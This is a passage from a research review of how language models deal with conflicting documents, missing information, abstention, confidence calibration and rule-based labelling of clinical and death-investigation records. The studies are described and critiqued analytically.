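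GPT-4o was the only model whose traces clearly changed with its answer, though this result is based on only 12 pairs. Its traces contained specific facts in one condition and statements of not knowing in the other. Where hidden reasoning was available, it was slightly more informative than the visible explanation because it differed more between opposite answers, mainly due to Gemini. Turning on built-in reasoning did not reliably change the explanation users see.

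On obscure questions, models gave slightly higher confidence ratings when they had known the fact beforehand, but prior knowledge accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings. Models tended to give lower ratings when they followed the document. In the own-knowledge condition, however, Claude often followed the document with high confidence despite being told to rely on what it knew. A rating of 4 or 5 is therefore weak evidence that a model had good grounds for its choice.

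### Training on worked examples of conflict

Developers can train a model on reasoning traces that handle conflicts properly, rather than just prompting it to reason. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025, revised 2026), Mishra, Sharma and colleagues did this with four older open models and 943 training and validation examples.

Each training trace judges every document in turn as supporting an answer, partly supporting one or irrelevant. It records a key fact from each useful document and a rough label for the quality of the source. Then it names the relationship between the documents, which can be no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions, outdated information or misinformation. Finally, the model writes an answer with citations or declines to answer. For the patient file, such a trace might run:

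Note 1 partly supports an answer, since tuberculosis was suspected in March but the culture was still pending. Note 2 supports an answer because the culture was negative and treatment stopped in April. Note 3 offers partial support, as it lists tuberculosis but reports no new chest finding. The notes conflict because some of the information is outdated. The patient does not appear to have tuberculosis [note 2].

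The quality label would be little help here because Mishra and colleagues derive it from a document's web address. It would not distinguish a doctor who had a test result from one who copied an old diagnosis.

Training greatly improved the models' decisions about when to refuse, which the next section covers, but had a mixed effect on their answers. For 487 test questions with a single correct answer, the table shows how often, in percent, the models adopted that answer. The long prompt explains the whole procedure in 1,965 words, while the short prompt has 40 words.

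| Model | Long prompt, before → after | Short prompt, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 → 69 | 76 → 69 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73 → 75 | 77 → 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 → 73 | 71 → 71 |
| Mistral 7B | 56 → 64 | 70 → 63 |

Training raised scores when the prompt was long, but mainly by reversing the drop that the long prompt had caused. Three of the four models did best untrained and with the short prompt. Some scores were lower because the model refused questions it could have answered. Even so, these traces are of little use to anyone who only needs the correct answer.

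Citation scores improved much more. Mishra and colleagues counted a claim as grounded only if a document supported it and the answer cited that document. With the short prompt, training raised this score from 0.03–0.11 to 0.79–0.86. But the short prompt doesn't mention the citation format, so an untrained model could answer well and still score close to zero. Across all the prompts, the share of supported claims with a citation rose by 36 points, while the share of cited documents that supported the claim barely changed.

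To test whether the traces themselves mattered, the researchers trained two of the models on the same examples with only the final answers. With the short prompt, the versions trained on traces adopted the correct answer more often, by 7.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.7 points for Llama, though the Llama difference is within the margin of error. Their grounding scores were about 14 and 15 points higher. The versions trained on traces also had a few extra examples and separate practice at judging documents, and their outputs were about ten times as long.

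Another test gave the trained models part of the trace already filled in correctly. Giving them correct notes on each document improved every measure of grounding and citation. Telling them the correct relationship between the documents only made them slightly better at responding as that kind of conflict requires. For these models, reading each document correctly seems to matter more than classifying the conflict.

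### Medical trials that disagree

Weighing medical trials, like judging a case file, requires deciding how much each piece of evidence is worth. Counting the trials on each side can give the wrong answer. Suppose a drug lowers the death rate by 4 percentage points in each of four equally large trials, with a margin of error of 5 points. Each trial alone is compatible with no effect, but pooling all four halves the margin of error to 2.5 points, and the benefit becomes clear. A model that simply counted four results of "no difference" would miss that benefit.

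In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 284 questions from reviews by Cochrane, an organisation whose experts assess and combine medical studies. They gave the models the studies behind each conclusion and asked whether a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, or whether the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient.

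Reasoning models were not consistently more accurate. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest, at 62%, ahead of its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. But a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on R1's outputs beat the original Llama. Every model had to write a rationale before answering, so these results compare two kinds of reasoning and don't include direct answers.

DeepSeek-V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion and 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models don't assess weak studies critically. But the gap is partly a result of their method. They used DeepSeek-V3 itself to decide whether each study agreed, so it was bound to do better on questions where it had already interpreted every study as supporting the review's conclusion. The pattern persisted when they told models to consider each study's design and grade its evidence,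 which is better support for their view.

Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) come closer to a matched test in *MedMeta*, where models wrote the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones). Given the correct abstracts, Qwen3 8B scored 2.72 out of 5 without built-in reasoning and 2.56 with it. The margins of error overlap, but the reasoning version also scored lower in all five other set-ups.

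In one of those set-ups, the researchers reversed the claims in every abstract. All the models wrote conclusions that followed the false versions and scored about 1. This shows that the models' medical knowledge did not override the documents. The result is weaker evidence of how they handle disagreement, since the reversed abstracts generally agreed with each other.

Newer models still have trouble when studies really do conflict. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collects 780 questions on which the abstracts of published studies disagree and nothing in them explains why. For example, some rat studies found that the hormone ANP stimulates renin release, and others found that it inhibits it. Two expert reviewers confirmed a preferred conclusion for each question. The eight models matched the experts only 4% to 34% of the time, even when told what kind of conflict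 they faced and instructed to choose.

A model classified these failures and attributed 69% to not choosing a main conclusion and only 1.5% to misreading. Not choosing may sometimes be the better scientific answer, and Zhang and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that other interpretations can have some support. But the instructions explicitly required the models to pick one, so not choosing was still a failure to do the task. A model can't hedge like this when it has to give a yes-or-no label, so the same difficulty would show up as a wrong answer or false confidence.

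Most of the models ran with reasoning off or at its minimum, so the low scores don't show what sustained reasoning would achieve. In a separate test, one model extracted each study's conditions and findings before answering, which more than doubled the tokens it used without improving the results. That fits the diagnosis, since copying out the evidence does little to help a model that has already read it correctly.

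*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of reasoning and direct answers on mixed experimental results. The researchers showed Qwen3-30B up to 16 results from biological experiments and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. The model did better when it reasoned first, but it did not beat a constant forecast of 50% either way. The researchers then trained one version to reason and another to answer immediately, rewarding both for accurate probabilities. Both improved a great deal, and the version that answered immediately did slightly better. On the hospital tasks, solved examples similarly removed the advantage of built-in reasoning.

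## Missing facts, ambiguous cases and confidence

Without note 2, the patient file is no longer enough to determine the label. A model that is allowed to abstain should do so and say that the culture result is missing. A model that has to answer should say "yes" with 60% confidence, based on the invented numbers used earlier. That answer would be wrong, because the missing note records a negative culture, but it would be reasonable given the rest of the file.

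Whether the model should abstain depends on how much harm a wrong label does compared with sending the file to a doctor. If a wrong label does ten times as much harm, the model should abstain whenever its best label has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. That chance is 40% without note 2 and 11% with it, so even the complete file is just above the threshold and should go to a doctor.

A reasoning trace can hide the gap by filling it:

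> Treatment for tuberculosis began on 3 March and usually lasts six months. No note records it stopping, so it was continuing in May. Doctors would have stopped it after a negative culture, so the culture must have been positive. Note 3 confirms the diagnosis. The answer is yes.

Another trace could fill the same gap the other way:

> A positive culture would have brought the patient back to the chest clinic, and the file records no such visit. The culture must have been negative. Answer: no.

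Each trace treats a plausible assumption about the culture as a fact and reasons from it, though neither misquotes the file. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes such failures as answers to a different question from the one the user asked. Here, the first trace answers a question about a patient with a positive culture. A direct answer might rest on the same assumption without showing it, so we need an experiment to find out whether reasoning makes models more or less likely to abstain.

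### Models that notice the gap and answer anyway

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, because deleting a number is an easy way to make a problem unanswerable. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on four sets of such questions. In the easiest set, each story is followed by a question from a different story, so a problem about Paco's cookies ends with the question of how many pencils "she" has. The other sets contain formulas with undefined variables, or problems missing a number or condition needed to solve them.

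Three of the models are based on Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct has no built-in reasoning, while the other two are reasoning models. The table shows how often each abstained, in percent.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | DeepSeek's reasoning version | s1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched story and question | 98.3 | 88.3 | 57.0 |
| Formula with undefined variables | 44.0 | 42.0 | 18.0 |
| Grade-school problem, one number removed | 44.0 | 24.6 | 16.0 |
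| Competition problem, one condition removed | 15.4 | 5.8 | 15.4 |

The reasoning versions mostly abstained less. But OpenAI's o1, which also has built-in reasoning, abstained on 55.7% of the grade-school problems, slightly more than any of the five models without it. So reasoning doesn't always make a model abstain less, and how developers train a model to reason probably matters a good deal.

The reasoning models usually flagged a possible problem in their traces. On the grade-school problems, 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's traces included doubt that the problem had a solution, and this doubt appeared on average by about the second step. R1 still abstained only 16.5% of the time. Its output was also 2.6 times as long as on the intact problems, and Fan and colleagues found that such traces contained repeated returns to the question and repeated guesses about what the user had meant.

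The size of this gap depends on what counts as noticing that information is missing or ambiguous. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted only traces that explicitly recognised the problem. On a mix of mathematics, history, science and medical questions, two open reasoning models recognised it in 45% and 53% of the unanswerable questions and abstained on 19% and 21%. Even by this stricter count, the models answered more than half of the questions they had recognised as unanswerable. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) uses a similar standard, with grading instructions that exclude "mere hesitation".

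Gu and colleagues closed much of the gap with a simple prompt. It told the models to check first whether they had all the necessary information, to say so if they did not, and otherwise to answer as briefly as possible. Abstention rose from 19% to 53% for one model and from 21% to 66% for the other, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points for both. The instruction to be brief may have helped too, since it left less room for guessing. Training the models to state whether a question was answerable before solving it raised abstention further, to 88% and 72%, but the trained models also refused 5% to 8% of answerable questions.

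For the patient file, such a prompt might ask the model to decide whether the notes are enough to answer the question and, if they are not, to name the missing fact and stop. Gu and colleagues included a medical dataset but reported the prompt's effect only as an average over all the questions.

### Does reasoning itself make models abstain less?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers much more than mathematics. It combines 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions lack context, some have unclear intent, and others rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion, depend on recent events or have no known answer. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built on and found that the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. One pair was s1.1 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so the finding partly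 overlaps with that of Fan and colleagues.

Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 up to 4,096 tokens made its answers to mathematics and science questions more accurate, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward used in training causes this by favouring definite answers. When they examined a model at successive stages of training, abstention fell at the stage that rewarded answers a program could check. Fan and colleagues found that after training on just 50 of R1's responses to unsolvable formulas, a small Qwen model wrote more and abstained less on grade-school problems.

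Models almost never abstained when they should have on MediQ, a set of medical diagnosis questions that is probably the part of *AbstentionBench* closest to the patient file. Non-reasoning models failed in the same way, so reasoning can't be the main cause.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth et al., 2026) extended the comparison to six model families, using a prompt that warned that information might be missing. The reasoning versions were still better at answering than at abstaining, while the reverse was true of the ordinary versions. The reasoning models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of the trace, and the rest of the trace may have hurt more than it helped. Training several small models with a penalty for reasoning past that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average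 and made traces 44% shorter.

The same study found that people abstained more reliably than the reasoning models and spent no longer on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. But the participants saw examples of both kinds and chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". The models were given only the general warning and had to point out the problem themselves in free text. Offering the model an explicit "cannot tell" label might narrow the difference.

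The models in each of these pairs were trained separately, so they can differ in more than whether they reason. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) instead switched built-in reasoning on and off in 13 models. Its questions are about the video game Minecraft, and 300 of them concern features added after the models' training. When the models had no documents to consult, reasoning significantly lowered abstention in eight of the 13 and significantly raised it in none. The average drop was 14 points.

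Most of the abstentions that disappeared became denials. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B with reasoning on replied that it "is not a recognized item in the game" and would give 0 points. The armour exists and gives 4. Thakur and colleagues count such replies as failures because the model had no grounds for ruling the item out. Counting denials as abstentions changes the measured effect of reasoning. Models judging the invented prequels made a similar error when they treated a detail as contradicting a novel because the novel didn't mention it.

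When the models received five passages from an older version of the game's wiki, reasoning raised abstention in some models and lowered it in others. This condition is closer to labelling a document, since the model can see what the text covers. Adding the passages raised average abstention from 17% to 56%, a far larger change than reasoning produced. The evidence that reasoning discourages abstention is therefore strong when models receive only a question, but weak when they also receive a text.

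### Refusing when the documents can't answer

The conflict study by Mishra and colleagues also supplies about five documents per question. For 128 of its 736 test questions, the documents do not support any answer. The researchers tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With a step-by-step prompt that included worked examples, the models correctly refused to answer between 32 and 85 of the 128 questions, depending on the model. With a second prompt, Chain-of-Note, which asked for notes on each document before the answer, they correctly refused none.

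Taking notes on each document evidently doesn't make a model check whether the documents contain enough information to answer. The score of zero for all three models might also reflect the scoring, because the study defines a refusal as one exact phrase. If the scorer looked only for that phrase, it would have missed refusals worded differently.

The step-by-step prompt also caused many unnecessary refusals. The published F1 scores imply that the model with 32 correct refusals wrongly refused about 52 answerable questions, and the model with 85 wrongly refused at least 110. Counting only correct refusals would make the second model look much better at judging when to refuse than it was.

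Training on worked traces, described in the previous section, did far more, raising the F1 score for refusals from at most 0.43 to at least 0.83 in all four models. The two models trained on final answers alone fell furthest short in precision, so more of their refusals were unnecessary. Learning to judge each document may help a model recognise when it has enough evidence.

A cautious model can also decline many answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues tested a small model that its developers had trained to abstain. It declined 89% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, compared with 36% for the original model, but attempted only 44% of the answerable ones.

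### Does reasoning make stated confidence more accurate?

To measure calibration, researchers group a model's answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. If a model assigns 100 labels with 90% confidence and 75 are right, the gap for that group is 15 points. The average gap across all groups, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of short questions. The reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-32B were about equally accurate, but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had a calibration error of 12.9 points and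 the reasoning model had one of 4.2. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave its confidence as either 85% or 95% on more than four-fifths of the questions.

The researchers then edited the reasoning model's traces, which allows a closer comparison because the model stays the same. The table shows the model's calibration error, in points, on TriviaQA and a second set of factual questions.

| What the model had written before answering | TriviaQA | NonambigQA |
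|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.0 | 35.9 |
| Its full trace | 4.2 | 19.5 |
| The trace without alternatives and backtracking | 16.1 | 34.1 |

Calibration was about as poor with a trace that only argued for the final answer as with no trace. The improvement seems to come from considering other answers, such as asking what the notes in the patient file would look like if the patient did not have tuberculosis. Ordinary models did not become better calibrated over the course of a normal step-by-step answer, but they did after seeing three examples of traces that explored alternatives.

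The paper also compares Qwen3-32B with built-in reasoning on and off, but these results are doubtful because the published figures for Qwen3 with reasoning on are identical to those for QwQ, a different model, on every measure. One set is presumably a copying error, which affects six of the 36 comparisons.

By contrast, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that longer reasoning made models more overconfident. The models were given statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports, in which scientists mark many findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence, and had to guess the hidden mark. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 48.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash increasingly overstated the scientists' confidence as its reasoning budget grew.

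This is a different kind of calibration. Yoon and colleagues measured how well a model estimates the chance that its own answer is right, while Lacombe and colleagues measured how well it identifies the experts' level of confidence. A model could guess "high" for a finding marked "medium" and correctly report that its guess had only a 40% chance of being right. It would be overconfident by Lacombe's measure but well calibrated by Yoon's. Later work does not always distinguish the two. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), for example, cites the climate result as evidence on calibration in general.

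The studies also made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues mainly compared some reasoning with none, while Lacombe and colleagues compared more reasoning with less. When Yoon and colleagues did test longer traces, by adding the word "Wait" to make the model continue, calibration did not reliably improve. The findings are therefore compatible. Considering alternatives helps, but continuing to reason after that adds little and may do harm. The two studies also tested reasoning models from different families, which could explain part of the difference in results.

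*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues that larger reasoning budgets cause overconfidence, and it defines a measure that could settle whether they do. The measure subtracts a model's accuracy from its average confidence in its own answers at budgets of about 0, 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens. It needs careful interpretation because overconfidence can grow even when accuracy improves. If a larger budget raised accuracy from 70% to 74% and confidence from 80% to 90%, overconfidence would grow from 10 to 16 points.

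Lacombe and colleagues suggest that access to information matters more than reasoning, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.3% once it could search the web. But the climate reports print the confidence mark right after each statement, so the model may have just looked up the answer.

None of these experiments used long documents or unanswerable questions. The reasoning model that Yoon and colleagues examined most closely also rarely gave a confidence below 55%, so the correct confidence for the incomplete patient file, 60%, is near the bottom of the model's usual range.

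### When competent readers disagree

The laboratory could supply the result missing from the patient file, but other documents stay ambiguous even when they are complete, because competent readers weigh the same evidence differently. The two emergency physicians, for example, chose the same rating only about half the time. A model that abstained on every such document would discard useful evidence. A more useful answer would report how opinion divides, for instance that 60 doctors in 100 would say "yes". If the model instead gave "yes" a probability of 99%, its answer would match the majority but understate the disagreement.

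*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning helps models match such a division. It used three sets of short texts in which 100 people had labelled each item. In two sets, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, the task is to choose which of two explanations better fits two observations. The study measured how far the probabilities that seven open reasoning models assigned to the labels were from the shares of people who chose them, before and after reasoning.

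Reasoning brought the models closer to the human split in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy, which depends only on the top label, rose for every model on two of the datasets but fell for five of the seven models on the third. Accuracy alone would not have shown the improvement on that dataset.

Chen and colleagues gave every model's traces to every other model and calculated how much of the variation in the results came from the trace and how much from the model reading it. The table shows these shares, in percent, for the dataset with the mixed accuracy results.

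| What varied | Due to the trace | Due to the model reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the top label | 99.5 | 0.1 |
| Distance from the human split | 8.7 | 83.3 |
| Agreement with people on the ranking of labels | 13.1 | 71.1 |

The trace almost completely determined the accuracy of the top label but had little influence on how the probability was spread over the labels. Its effect on accuracy came mostly late in the text. The trace accounted for only 4% of the variation in accuracy at the halfway point, and for 65% with the last tenth of the text removed.

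The timing suggests that the 99.5% simply reflects how traces end. Chen and colleagues note that traces tend to end with an explicit conclusion, and a model that reads "so the answer is neutral" will naturally choose "neutral". The conclusion doesn't indicate how many people would disagree. The 83.3% also describes little variation, since the distance from the human split ranged only from 0.070 to 0.086, where 0 is a perfect match.

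On the questions with two possible answers, which most resemble a yes-or-no label, the model still accounted for 77% of the variation in distance and the trace for 15%. If this carries over to case files, the trace could determine whether the answer is "yes", while the choice of model would have more influence on whether that "yes" has a probability of 60% or 95%.

### Higher accuracy, fewer cases found

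These probabilities matter a great deal when false alarms are harmful. A hospital might accept a system that flags patients for tuberculosis only if its false-positive rate, the share of patients without the disease whom it wrongly flags, is at most 1%. To stay within that limit, the hospital flags only the patients with the highest scores, so the system has to rank patients well at the top of the list.

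Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning's Razor*, studied this situation in two tasks, detecting unsafe content and hallucinations. They tested ordinary and reasoning models, with and without training for the task. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but under strict limits on false positives, models found more of the true cases without reasoning. Reasoning was better only when the limits were looser.

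One likely reason is that reasoning gives many answers almost the same very high score. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have tuberculosis. A 1% limit on false alarms then allows nine among the other 900. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Direct answers | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged, no limit | 80 | 90 |
| False alarms, no limit | 90 | 45 |
| Overall accuracy | 89.0% | 94.5% |
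| True cases flagged within the limit | 50 | 18 |

The direct answers have a range of scores, so the hospital can raise the threshold until only nine false alarms remain and still catch 50 true cases. With reasoning, all 135 flagged patients score 99%, so no threshold separates the true cases from the false alarms. The hospital can only pick a fifth of the flagged patients at random, which gives about nine false alarms and 18 true cases. Reasoning halved the false alarms and raised accuracy by 5.5 points, but with a limit of nine false alarms, the hospital misses 32 more true cases than it would with direct answers.

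If the model takes its label from the conclusion of the trace, a weak argument and a strong one can produce nearly the same probability. A wrong assumption about a missing culture result could then put a healthy patient at the top of the list, next to patients with positive tests. Real scores would not all be identical, but the results of Chen and colleagues make this mechanism plausible.

Chegini and colleagues also found that scores from the model's token probabilities worked much better at strict limits than the confidence the model stated in words. A simple combination of the answers with and without reasoning kept the strengths of both. Hospitals could use that combination only with models that let them turn off reasoning and see token probabilities.

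## Death-investigation reports: coding rules, quotations and checks

Because probabilities and thresholds can't correct a label based on a misread file, several groups have tried to improve the reading. They give the model exact labelling rules, ask it to quote its evidence, or have another model check its work. Much of this research uses the National Violent Death Reporting System, a US government database. For most deaths, it holds one account drawn from coroner or medical examiner records and another from police records. Trained coders use the records to mark whether circumstances such as a job problem, an eviction or a bereavement were present. The research described here uses the records of suicides.

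The files are real, and their two accounts can differ, but each account is short, typically 150 to 300 words according to *Suicide Mortality During the Perinatal Period*. Nobody selected the files for conflicting evidence, so they are a better test of labelling rules than of long narratives.

### How far to trust the labels

A second coder checks only about 5% of cases. To look for mistakes in the rest, Wang, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly trained a classifier on part of the data and used it to predict the remaining labels. They flagged a label if the classifier's prediction differed from it in all five rounds (*Uncovering Misattributed Suicide Causes through Annotation Inconsistency Detection in Death Investigation Notes*, 2024).

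In Ohio, this flagged 159 of 1,077 labels for "family relationship crisis", which means a family problem in the two weeks before the death. Two people reread those files and found that 89 of the 159 labels were wrong. In 87 of the 89, the coder had missed a crisis.

Ohio's coders had marked a crisis as present in 470 cases and absent in 607. Even if every other label was right, a flawless reader would match only 92% of the official labels and have an F1 score of 0.91. The researchers chose the crisis circumstance partly because classifiers did badly on it, so labels for more clear-cut circumstances may be more reliable.

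A label can also be correct but impossible to infer from the account. Coders use the original records both to choose the labels and to write the accounts, according to *Psychosocial and pandemic-related circumstances of suicide deaths in 2020*. If a coder based a label on a fact but left it out of the account, the model can't recover that fact.

*Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (Ranjit, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3 70B agreed with the coders on 85% of labels across 50 circumstances. For six circumstances with low agreement, an expert then labelled 300 narratives without seeing the model's or the coder's label. The expert found the coder's label inconsistent with the narrative in 38% of the cases where model and coder disagreed, and in 13% of those where they agreed. A file is therefore worth rereading when the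 two disagree, though their agreement doesn't prove that the label is right.

### A name or a full set of rules

Martin, Feng and Peng (2026), in *Comparing LLM and Fine-Tuned Model Performance on NVDRS Circumstance Extraction*, tested how much the official coding manual helps GPT-5.2. They chose 25 circumstances that take some inference to recognise, and for nearly all of them used 100 narratives with the circumstance and 100 without. One prompt identified the circumstance only by name. The other added a definition, detailed guidance, and examples of when to answer yes or no. With both prompts, the model had to give a quotation before the label.

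The model's macro F1, the unweighted average of its F1 scores across the circumstances, was 0.855 when the model had only each circumstance's name and 0.883 when it had the full coding rules.

F1 rose most for "household substance abuse", from 0.309 to 0.812. Coders record this circumstance only if the victim was under 18, someone else misused alcohol or drugs, and that person lived in the same household. These invented cases show how easily a plain reading can lead to the wrong code.

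| What the file describes | Plain reading | Coding rules |
|---|---|---|
| A man of 40 who lived alone and drank heavily | yes | no |
| A 15-year-old whose father used drugs and lived elsewhere | probably yes | no |
| A 15-year-old whose stepfather drank heavily in the family home | yes | yes |

The name doesn't indicate that adults should be excluded, and the model could not infer that condition by reasoning about the narrative. In the murder mysteries, too, stating the rule helped GPT-4 far more than asking it to reason.

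Martin and colleagues publish scores with margins of error rather than counts, but the counts can be calculated from them. Given only the name, GPT-5.2 found 17 true cases and made 76 errors, nearly all of them false alarms. Given the rules, it found 13 true cases and made six errors. The rules therefore removed 74 false alarms but also lost four true cases.

These figures also imply that the test contained at most 19 true cases of household substance abuse, yet this one circumstance accounts for 0.020 of the 0.028 rise in macro F1. Across the other 24 circumstances, the rules raised the average F1 by only 0.008; 14 scores rose and 10 fell.

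### When the rules lowered the score

The largest drop in F1, from 0.784 to 0.675, was on "other addiction", which covers addictions such as gambling. Martin and colleagues suspect that the examples in the prompt were too restrictive and led the model to reject valid cases that didn't resemble them.

The counts, worked out in the same way, support this explanation.

| Prompt for "other addiction" | True cases found, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 100 | Accuracy |
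|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 91 | 41 | 75.0% |
| Full rules | 51 | 0 | 75.5% |

The rules made the model much stricter but left its accuracy almost unchanged. Whether stricter labelling is worse depends on how people use the labels. Only 1,368 of the 191,696 narratives in the training data have this label. At the rates in the table, the name-only prompt would flag about 1,245 of those, along with 78,000 false cases. The full rules would find about 700 true cases with far fewer false alarms, although 100 negative files are too few to establish that the false-alarm rate is zero.

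Since the rules helped with some circumstances and hurt with others, the researchers wrote a program to choose the prompt. It scores the manual's examples of when to answer "no". An example that sounds like a "yes" until the word "but" adds three points, while a plain statement that the problem is absent subtracts one. If the total is above two, the program uses the full rules. This raised macro F1 to 0.893, close to the 0.897 that perfect choices would have achieved. The program looks for words such as "argued", "moved" and "stressor", which suit these circumstances, so it may choose less well elsewhere.

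Having the rules also doesn't guarantee that a model will apply them. Ranjit and colleagues gave Llama the official rules and had it reason step by step. They report that in 70% of a sample of false alarms on two mental-health circumstances, Llama cited facts that don't count under the rules, such as financial stress. The exact percentage is doubtful, because their published error rates imply only about 13 false alarms in the test set, while the sample supposedly had 50.

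Their sample of missed cases is more useful. In 88% of these, only one of the two accounts contained the relevant evidence. The model may have treated the lack of evidence in the other account as evidence against the circumstance. But the researchers don't report how often only one account contained the evidence in cases the model got right, so this could be common throughout the database.

Better rules can improve a model's agreement with the coders. For 12 circumstances, Ranjit and colleagues had a model write its own rules, starting from only the circumstance's name and revising them in response to its errors. Agreement was about 80% with these rules and about 75% with the official ones. The model's rules included more specific instructions and examples from narratives. Some of the gain may come from the model learning the coders' habits, since their labels determined what counted as an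 error.

### Reasoning about the last two weeks

Martin and colleagues never compared direct answers with reasoned ones, so their results don't show whether reasoning helps. They also excluded circumstances that depend on timing, which are the closest match to superseded evidence.

They also cut each narrative at 3,500 characters, or roughly 600 words. This probably affected few files, since only about 5% of the inputs in the 2024 study by Wang and colleagues exceeded 512 tokens, a somewhat shorter limit. But a cut removes the end of a file, where a later statement may overturn an earlier one, and it could remove much of the second account.

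An older experiment on the same database does include timing and a direct answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Stage Large Language Model Framework for Extracting Suicide-Related Social Determinants*, asked GPT-3.5 whether each of 18 circumstances had occurred in the two weeks before a death. With the step-by-step prompt, the model had to check whether the file mentioned the circumstance, then whether it occurred in those two weeks.

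Step-by-step prompting lowered F1 by an average of about 4 points on the ten rarer circumstances and raised it by about 3 on the eight common ones. Results for individual circumstances varied much more, from a loss of 20 points on school problems to a gain of 18 on the recent suicide of a friend or relative. Because of this spread, the small overall average change is little help in predicting the effect on any particular label.

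The prompt was also a weak test of reasoning. It included an instruction to find the relevant sentences, but the output format allowed only two short answers. The model may have written little more than "mentioned: yes" before its verdict.

Wang and colleagues also tried the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on a smaller sample. It had the highest precision on 14 of 16 circumstances but the highest recall on only three. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 whether a circumstance had contributed to the death, but asked GPT-3.5 only whether it had occurred. The stricter question could by itself produce fewer but more accurate positive labels.

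### What a quotation can establish

An evaluator can check a quotation against the patient file. If a model claims that the file contains the words "Sputum culture positive for tuberculosis", a simple program can search for them and reject the reply if they are missing.

*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of check on replies from 46 models, which had labelled 380 clinical notes for 29 conditions. The check was used to audit the evidence rather than to correct the labels, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the check would improve accuracy. Martin and colleagues don't measure the effect of quotations either, because both their prompts required quotations.

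An exact match will also reject a genuine quotation if the model has corrected a typing error or left out a word. A looser match avoids this but may accept a sentence in which the model has changed "negative" to "positive".

Checking quotations does not reveal evidence that the model overlooked, because when a model misses a condition, there may be no quotation to check. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among the better models tested by Mukherjee and colleagues, had a precision of 79% but a recall of 67%, so it missed a third of the conditions present.

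Even a perfect match proves only that the quoted words are in the document. The copied "Diagnoses: tuberculosis" in note 3 of the patient file would pass this check, although the April culture had already superseded it. The prompt in the clinical-notes study allowed the same mistake because it did not tell models to separate current conditions from past ones.

Genuine quotations can also be one-sided. A model could quote the suspicion in note 1 and the diagnosis in note 3, answer "yes", and pass the check without mentioning the negative culture.

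Context can also change what a quotation means. In one death-investigation file, a partner had "kicked" the victim out after an argument. Every model found this passage but mislabelled it as an eviction or loss of housing. The coder did not label it that way, and Martin and colleagues agree with the coder because the couple lived together and the episode looked like a temporary dispute.

*Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* (Saha and Edgcomb, 2026) warns that models reading mental-health notes may let a patient's denial override other evidence or treat past symptoms as current. It recommends a short written rationale for diagnosing such errors, but says the rationale doesn't directly improve the labels. This is practical advice, not the result of a controlled comparison.

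A more demanding prompt would ask for the best quotation on each side, its date, and anything that weakens it. For the patient file, a good reply might contain:

| Label | Quotation | Date | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | "Diagnoses: tuberculosis" | 19 May | The visit was for knee pain, and the note reports no new chest finding |
| No | "Sputum culture negative for tuberculosis" | 28 April | Some patients with the disease test negative |

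A program could check the quotations and dates, but a person would still have to judge the last column. None of these studies tested such a prompt, but it would at least make it easier to notice when a model leaves out note 2.

### Asking another model to check

Wang and colleagues split the labelling of death-investigation files into three stages. A model picks out sentences relevant to a circumstance, another model checks each sentence separately, and a final step chooses the label based on the remaining sentences. The check raised the accuracy of the selected evidence from 59.3% to 73.1%. A much smaller model trained only for that check reached 86.6%.

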